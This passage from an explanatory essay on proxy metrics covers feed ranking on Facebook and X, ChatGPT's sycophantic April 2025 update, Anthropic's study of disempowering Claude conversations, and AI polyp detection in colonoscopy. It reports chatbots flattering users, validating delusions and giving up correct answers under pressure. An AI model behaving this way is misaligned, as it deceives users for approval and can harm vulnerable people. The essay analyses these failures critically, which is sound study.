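Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with it. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) had earlier defended the 2018 change as one of several steps that reduced divisive news in the feed.

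Some evidence supports this. Anger was an effective way to get attention before 2018, and Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2017 report which found that highly political publishers were already especially good at provoking it. The findings about close connections also suggest that the change did some of what Facebook had promised. But Stone was answering a larger accusation than the company's data scientists had made. They had claimed only that Facebook's formula rewarded people for adding to political division, not that Facebook had created it.

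A purely chronological feed has drawbacks too. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that people like ranked feeds more, and that use drops immediately where Facebook switches ranking off. The employee also thought ranking had changed what friendship on the site meant, because people could collect friends they hardly cared about and the algorithm would hide most of those friends' posts.

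### An audit of Twitter

Outside researchers have had more success in studying Twitter, now called X, which let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

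The random order kept fatigue from affecting one feed's ratings more than the other's. However, nobody was randomly assigned to use a particular feed over time, so the study measures what the algorithm selected and how people reacted to individual tweets, but not how months of use would affect them.

The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

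| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for judging the metric. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, which a company could easily take as proof that they preferred it. But when asked, users liked its tweets only slightly better overall, and they liked its political tweets less. The ranked feed also made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, as well as a little happier.

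An independent audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that the algorithm selected more emotional tweets than a chronological feed would have. Earlier evidence, such as *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), was correlational and could not separate the algorithm's contribution from users' choices of whom to follow.

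Milli and colleagues then simulated an obvious alternative, a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is also a proxy, and it doesn't account for their exposure to opponents. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply without the extra shift towards the reader's own side.

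The study's limits could push the results in either direction. Its participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm also affected the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them, and people who post may have learned to write what it promotes. If so, the comparison understates the algorithm's influence.

A newer study suggests why an engagement score might pick posts that users dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American users of X said they valued, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts had a slight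 negative correlation with users' values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

People's likes and reposts matched their values. Their replies matched much less closely, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, apparently because people often reply to disagree. That explanation is plausible but rests on little data, since the team analysed engagement from only 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. X's published code has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, close to the 30 to 1 ratio that Facebook chose for comments.

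### Whether feeds change attitudes

Showing people hostile posts does not necessarily make them more hostile. Milli and colleagues asked for people's reactions right after each tweet, and those feelings may fade within minutes. They contrast their results with a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. That experiment measured people's general dislike of the other party between two weeks and three months after it began, and found no significant effect.

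Other experiments have tested whether making a feed less hostile reduces engagement. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts with a lot of partisan hostility further down people's Twitter feeds, and users liked and shared posts as much as before. Milli and colleagues call such results far from conclusive, but the results fit what Facebook saw when it stopped counting angry reactions.

The null result on attitudes is evidence against the strongest claims about algorithms and polarisation, but it does little to rebut the complaints from Poland and Spain. An experiment of this kind changes the feeds of only some readers. A party's media team still writes for the whole audience and has the same reason as before to attack its opponents. If the score did harm mainly by changing what people wrote, both groups in the experiment would have been reading the resulting posts.

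## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Facebook had to work out from people's behaviour whether they valued a post. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, gets more direct feedback because users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 it gave those ratings a bigger part in training a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

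*Sycophancy* in an AI model is a tendency to agree with users or praise them when an accurate or critical answer would serve them better. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the "single-minded" pursuit of human approval. Flattery is the most obvious form, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

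### Training on several scores

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned to predict text from a vast amount of writing. It then trains this model on ideal responses that people or other models have written. The last stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers:

1. The model gets a prompt and writes some responses.
2. The training system scores each response on a set of *reward signals*. One signal might reflect whether the answer is correct, and another whether users like it.
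3. The system combines the scores, counting some signals more heavily than others.
4. It adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with other prompts.

The choice of signals and their weights therefore shapes how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

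Suppose a user plans to spend their savings on a restaurant on a street where two others have just closed, and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. ChatGPT could honestly explain the risk or flatter the user by praising their courage. The training system scores each answer on a primary signal, which represents the quality of the advice, and an approval signal, which represents how likely the user is to give a thumbs-up.

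| Answer | Primary signal | Approval signal | Total if approval has 20% of the weight | Total if approval has 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is one third. When *w* is larger, training makes the flattering answer more likely, although the honest one still scores higher on the primary signal.

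In the same example, two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal starts with 80 points of weight and approval with 20. One team raises approval to 30 points, which gives it 27 percent of the total. Another team, working from the original settings, cuts the primary signal to 55 points, which also gives approval 27 percent. The honest answer still scores higher under either change alone. If the company adopts both, approval has 30 of 85 points, or 35 percent, and the flattering answer scores higher.

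OpenAI often tests small adjustments to training separately, then combines them into a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which "had looked beneficial individually". One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

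OpenAI had a good reason to use the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company also suspected the chatbot's memory of past conversations, which made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It published these findings only a week after the release and called them an early assessment.

### The release and the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously, for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many candidates for the April update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, which the company then A/B tested on some users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return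 the next day, and the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's messages, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

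According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI then examined how they had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company's public diagnosis was less definite but pointed to the same signal.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the Times counts the March version among them. Restoring an even earlier version would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

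The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to have caused most of these crises. It also isn't possible to tell from the cases how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway.

### What each test showed

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it required before a launch tracked sycophancy, although the company's own rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

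The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users. They also covered serious subjects such as suicide and health, but they would have revealed little about how the model responded to a well-meaning user with a bad business plan.

The A/B test compared users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings in training, so the test partly measured whether that training had worked.

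Measuring whether users return each day has a similar problem. Before the update, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent visits are therefore a poor sign that a user is doing well, although the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

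Only OpenAI's expert testers raised doubts. They spent time talking to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told The Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was never part of the formal test results, but the second suggests the warning was much clearer.

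Managers released the update despite these doubts because the numbers were favourable and the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI now calls that decision wrong. The blogger Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time. A few employees with strong opinions about style disliked the new version, but they had no measurements to support their view, and the intended users preferred it. The A/B test could only show that people liked the new version. The testers had noticed a possible reason, but nobody had measured whether this quality was good for users.

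### Promised changes and later models

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier in the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. The fuller account added changes to the release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
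- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Spot checks by experts count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them and comment.
- OpenAI improves its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in its next major model, GPT-5, released in August 2025. To train the model, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among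 free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

OpenAI had added a measure of sycophancy, which its other signals omitted, much as the hospital software's developer had added a measure of illness to one of cost. But it is unclear how similar the scores used in testing and training are. If they are similar, the model may have learned partly to avoid whatever the scoring system classifies as sycophancy.

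There is less outside evidence, and it is less direct. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an assessment by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims that an October update cut inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. This is again the company's own figure, and it covers much more than sycophancy.

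Complaints also continued. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One user with health anxiety wrote that GPT-5 "agrees with everything". The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so their collection can't show whether the problem had become rarer.

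Other users missed the old flattery. Some said GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had better measures of sycophancy by then, but daily use was still one of the numbers it most wanted to increase.

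### How users rate conversations that could harm them

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for a similar conflict in its own product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations with "disempowerment potential", those that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways they wouldn't stand by. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed a user's theory that relatives and government agents were stalking them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote a user's messages to a love interest word for word.

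The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. A Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for coding help, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

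About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Claude usually distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and seldom by making things up.

To study approval, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for the whole sample.

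The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and later regretting it. But when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average. Users who believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to give a low rating to a chatbot that confirmed it.

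These user ratings can't show that the harmful quality of a conversation caused the approval. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who want reassurance may also be generous raters. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that personal topics get better ratings than coding.

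They also tested a *preference model* trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A preference model predicts which of several answers people would prefer, so it can supply a reward signal in training. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Choosing from more answers made the chosen ones neither much more nor much less disempowering. So although users seemed to like disempowering answers, the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

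Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, but the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the same year. The company can't tell whether the rise came from a change in Claude's behaviour, in its users or in their reasons for giving ratings.

### Experiments on users

Experiments can separate the effect of sycophancy from the traits of people who seek it out. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises three earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's views more extreme and more certain. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions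 when solving technical problems.

Naveed and Fain studied whether people like an assistant more as it becomes more sycophantic. They compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful. They told two sycophantic versions to validate the user, one gently and the other even at the expense of the facts. The default version had no such instructions.

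The researchers first tested all four on standard questions. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. In another, the model judged the same quarrel twice, once as told by each side.

| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after pressure from the user | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
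| Default | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The first column shows that the instructions left the model's knowledge almost unchanged, but they did change whether it stuck to a correct answer when somebody objected. The default version was already quite sycophantic. On three sets of opinion questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time, where a neutral model would average 50. This is one of the few independent results on an OpenAI model later than GPT-5, but the model is small and there is no comparison with GPT-4o, so the result can't show whether sycophancy had decreased.

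The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Participants rated the objective version lowest. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default. People also trusted it less than the default, even though it held on to correct answers much more reliably.

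Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures, even though one of them almost always gave in to pressure.

This experiment and a second one found little sign that sycophancy changed what people thought or produced. In the first, participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. In the second, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used. The discussions were short and the emails fairly easy, so these results don't contradict the earlier experiments on personal conflicts and politics.

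People may have rated the objective version low because of its cold tone more than because it contradicted them, since the instructions changed both its tone and its willingness to disagree. If so, a warmer assistant could be just as accurate without losing approval. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two explanations. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the study does not show anyone choosing a wrong answer over a right one.

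### How the results fit together

On this evidence, approval falls when an assistant pushes back, but it doesn't rise much as ordinary agreeableness turns into obvious flattery. A company that trains on approval therefore has a reason to make its assistant less candid. If it also uses approval to check the finished model, it may get no warning when the flattery becomes extreme.

Users preferred HH in the April A/B test, which seems to count against the second point, but some of that preference may have been for other changes in HH, including changes to memory and fresher data. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each experiment, too few to detect a small preference for flattery. The higher ratings in Anthropic's data may partly reflect who was asking, since people who seek agreement are likely to be pleased when they get it, an effect that random assignment removes.

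It is also odd that users liked HH in testing but complained loudly after its release. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Compliments that are pleasant at first can also become irritating with repetition. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Some people want the affirmation and say it helps them. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it deliberately, and argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. This is a reasonable objection to making a chatbot uniformly blunt, but it is weak evidence that sycophancy benefits users, because it relies on the same users' approval and other people on the forum described their attachment to ChatGPT's praise as an addiction.

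OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would address part of the problem. A user who sends a message and regrets it the next day can report that, and the ratings in Anthropic's study did fall in such cases. Delayed feedback would help much less with false beliefs. The Reddit users who caught ChatGPT flattering them often did so by checking its answers against something they already knew, or by giving it ideas they knew were bad. A person who asks because they don't know the answer can't make these checks, and may be just as satisfied with a wrong answer a year later.

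## Polyp-detecting AI in colonoscopy

The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one precancerous polyp, is a much better measure of a doctor's work than a thumbs-up is of a chatbot's advice. A pathologist confirms each finding under a microscope, and large studies link higher rates to fewer later cancers. AI tools raise the rate in most trials, but nobody yet knows whether the tools prevent cancer.

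In a colonoscopy, an *endoscopist* guides a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can slowly turn into cancer. The endoscopist usually removes them during the examination, so a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

### The adenoma detection rate

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, as a surrogate endpoint for cancer prevention. Counting the patients who later develop bowel cancer would be more direct, but these cases are rare and take years to appear. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, put them at about 1 percent of patients in the ten years after a screening or follow-up examination.

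The adenoma detection rate became the standard because endoscopists miss many adenomas and differ widely in how many they find. When patients had two examinations in a row, the first missed about 26 percent of adenomas. Spadaccini and colleagues also describe a study of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists, whose detection rates ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 percent. Patients whose doctors were in the top fifth had a 48 percent lower risk of cancer between examinations than those whose doctors were in the bottom fifth. Each additional percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a 3 percent lower risk. European and American societies have set a minimum rate of 25 percent, and *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives the current American target as 35 percent.

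The evidence for the detection rate is much stronger than the evidence cardiologists had for suppressing premature beats before the CAST trial. But the colonoscopy study compares doctors with one another, and a doctor with a high detection rate may be more careful in general, finding large and awkward growths as well as small ones. If a tool raises the rate only by finding more small ones, the 3 percent rule may not hold. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study that linked an increase in the rate to fewer bowel cancers and deaths. That study is closer to the right comparison, but it predates the trials of AI tools.

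The rate also counts a patient with one adenoma the same as a patient with six, so an endoscopist can't raise it by continuing to look carefully after finding the first. The usual calculation excludes sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale growths that can also become cancer. The rate also doesn't reflect how dangerous an adenoma is. Doctors worry most about *advanced adenomas*, which *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) defines as those at least 10 millimetres across or with certain worrying features under the microscope.

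### How the tool works

The endoscopist pushes the camera to the far end of the bowel, then slowly pulls it back while inspecting the lining, usually for at least six minutes. *Computer-aided detection* software uses a neural network to analyse the video in real time and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes also playing a sound. The endoscopist decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it. A pathologist later identifies the removed tissue.

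The software can only detect what the camera shows, so it misses polyps behind folds that the endoscopist hasn't opened up. It also gives false alarms. In the trial reported in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024), the median examination had two false alarms that lasted more than three seconds, and the most common cause was an ordinary fold in the bowel wall. Counts that include brief flashes are much higher. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites 26 or 27 per examination.

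### Trials of the detection rate

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent summary. It combines 48 randomised trials of 16 tools, with 38,986 patients in total. Each trial compared one tool with ordinary colonoscopy. To compare the tools with each other, the paper uses a *network meta-analysis*, which estimates how several treatments compare even when no trial has tested them against each other.

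The evidence was moderately strong for three tools. ENDO-AID raised the adenoma detection rate by 26 percent in relative terms, CADEYE by 18 percent and GI Genius by 15 percent. For an endoscopist who finds adenomas in 35 percent of patients, those increases would mean rates of about 44, 41 and 40 percent. The results changed little when the researchers excluded trials whose authors had ties to the manufacturers.

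Results varied considerably between trials. In six of the 48, the detection rate was lower with the tool, usually by only a few points. Maas and colleagues found almost no difference among 497 patients of experienced endoscopists, whose detection rates were 38.4 percent with the tool and 37.7 percent without it. Their trial was too small to exclude a useful gain, but other trials have had similar results. ReachMD reports no significant improvement among 914 patients at private practices in Germany. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports the same for a randomised trial of 757 people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer.

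Results from routine practice conflict too. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried a tool for three months and found adenomas in 40.1 percent of patients with it and 41.8 percent without it, so the unit stopped using it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a far larger study, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received the tool and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those that did not. This is strong evidence that the gain is not limited to trials.

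Part of the variation may come from doctors looking more carefully when they know the tool is on, as they do in most trials. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study that removed this effect by hiding the software's output from the endoscopists while a second observer watched it and noted anything they had missed. The tool added only 1.1 percentage points to the detection rate.

Barkun and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists. In a trial, everyone has to use the tool in roughly the same way, but in ordinary practice doctors choose how to use it. Doctors early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Those in mid-career used the tool as a backup and learned to ignore false alarms, while most of the oldest group found the boxes distracting and stopped using it. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is,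 but they suggest why the same software might produce different results in different hospitals.

### Which adenomas account for the gain

A randomised trial at four Taiwanese hospitals with already high detection rates shows what the extra findings consist of. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, analysed 1,356 participants, most of whom had tested positive for hidden blood in their stool.

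| Result | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Adenomas per examination | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Adenomas of 5 mm or less per examination | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The difference in the number of adenomas was statistically significant, but the difference in the detection rate just missed significance. Of the 0.21 extra adenomas per examination, 0.16 were 5 millimetres or smaller. The number of advanced adenomas was nearly the same in both groups. The tool seemed to help less experienced endoscopists most, raising their detection rate from 47.9 to 58.0 percent.

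The headline metric can rise without any change in the findings that matter most. Suppose endoscopists examine 1,000 patients and find an adenoma in 300, including 60 with an advanced one. Tool A adds 50 patients whose only adenoma is tiny. Tool B adds only 10 patients, but each has an advanced adenoma that the endoscopist would have missed.

| | Patients with any adenoma found | Detection rate | Patients with an advanced adenoma found | Advanced detection rate |
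|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 300 | 30% | 60 | 6% |
| Tool A | 350 | 35% | 60 | 6% |
| Tool B | 310 | 31% | 70 | 7% |

Tool A is five times as good as Tool B when judged by the detection rate. The 3 percent rule would predict about 15 percent fewer later cancers with Tool A, even though endoscopists using it removed no extra advanced adenomas. If Tool B's 10 patients already had a small adenoma on record, the detection rate would stay at 30 percent and Tool B would appear to have no effect.

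Real tools probably fall somewhere between the two. Zhou cites a meta-analysis in which endoscopists found advanced growths, including cancers, in 12.7 percent of patients with a tool and 11.5 percent without one. This gain is small but would matter if real. The same meta-analysis found no clear difference in the number of advanced adenomas per examination. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) reviews two large trials in people with positive stool tests, and neither trial found more advanced growths with a tool. Endoscopists in such trials are often very good already, and large growths are easier to see, so the software may have little to add.

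Finding tiny adenomas can be useful because some would eventually grow. But their short-term risk is low, and patients may have another colonoscopy before the adenomas become dangerous.

### Extra removals and check-ups

The trials offer little evidence for an early worry that the software would prompt doctors to remove many polyps with no potential to become cancer. In Taiwan, doctors removed such a polyp from 4.6 percent of patients examined with the tool and 4.1 percent of those examined without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Endoscopists seem to be fairly good at dismissing false alarms, at least at hospitals like these.

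The evidence of extra follow-up is better. Doctors schedule a patient's next colonoscopy partly based on what they found in the last one. Under American guidelines, 10.4 percent of patients in the tool group were due back in three to five years, compared with 7.2 percent of the others. The gap was wider among patients with a positive stool test, at 13.2 percent against 7.3 percent. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 32 more would have an early repeat examination if doctors used the tool.

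The difference nearly vanished when the researchers applied European guidelines to the same patients. 18.4 percent of the tool group and 17.9 percent of the others then needed a repeat examination after three years. This is probably because patients with three or four small adenomas need an early repeat examination under the American guidelines, while the European ones set a higher threshold. The side effect therefore depends partly on the choice of guideline, and a health system could reduce it without changing the tool.

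A repeat colonoscopy means another day of fasting and laxatives, and it uses an appointment someone else could have had. The extra examinations might also catch something, but Hsu and colleagues did not follow their patients long enough to find out. They regard the balance between better detection and the demand on resources as an open question.

### Alert fatigue

People can learn to ignore alarms that are often false. In the veterans' study, half of the endoscopists who answered a survey said the tool gave too many false alarms, although most still supported using it.

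In *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of alert fatigue in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. They sorted the examinations by their place in each endoscopist's working day and compared detection rates.

| | First three examinations of the day | Later examinations |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 49.9% | 39.9% |
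| Without the tool | 39.4% | 40.9% |

The tool seemed to help a lot in the morning but not at all later in the day. Ordinary tiredness explains this poorly, because endoscopists working without the tool did as well late in the day as early. The researchers inferred fatigue from the pattern but did not measure it. They have no record of whether doctors ignored more alerts as the day went on, and patients with later appointments may have differed from those with earlier ones. The work has appeared only as a conference abstract, which gives too little detail to judge these possibilities.

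If the pattern holds up, a hospital that calculated one detection rate for the whole day would see a modest improvement and might never learn that its afternoon patients got none of it. Those patients missed a benefit but suffered no apparent harm, since endoscopists did no worse late in the day with the tool than without it.

### The Polish deskilling study

*Deskilling* is a loss of unaided ability after working with a tool. A detection rate recorded with the software on doesn't measure it. Deskilling matters when the software fails or a doctor moves to a clinic without it.

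Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the tool turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, 795 from roughly the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it.

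The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Yet their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could have been from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. If the tool's gains are discounted because they consist mainly of tiny adenomas, this loss should be discounted too. But the study was too small to settle whether detection of advanced adenomas changed, since its figures are compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

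A plausible mechanism is that endoscopists who get used to waiting for a box search less actively, even on days when the software is off. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, which several of the study's commentators cite, people's eyes moved over less of the picture when they watched colonoscopy videos with the software on.

### Objections and replies

The main weakness of the Polish study is that it compares two periods rather than randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the kinds of patients seen.

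The patients in the second period were a little younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the number of adenomas. But more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas than women, which would raise it. Zhou accepts that the researchers adjusted for what they could but thinks other differences probably remained. For example, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 percent of patients. She also notes that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. If they were rushed in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas whether or not AI had affected their skills.

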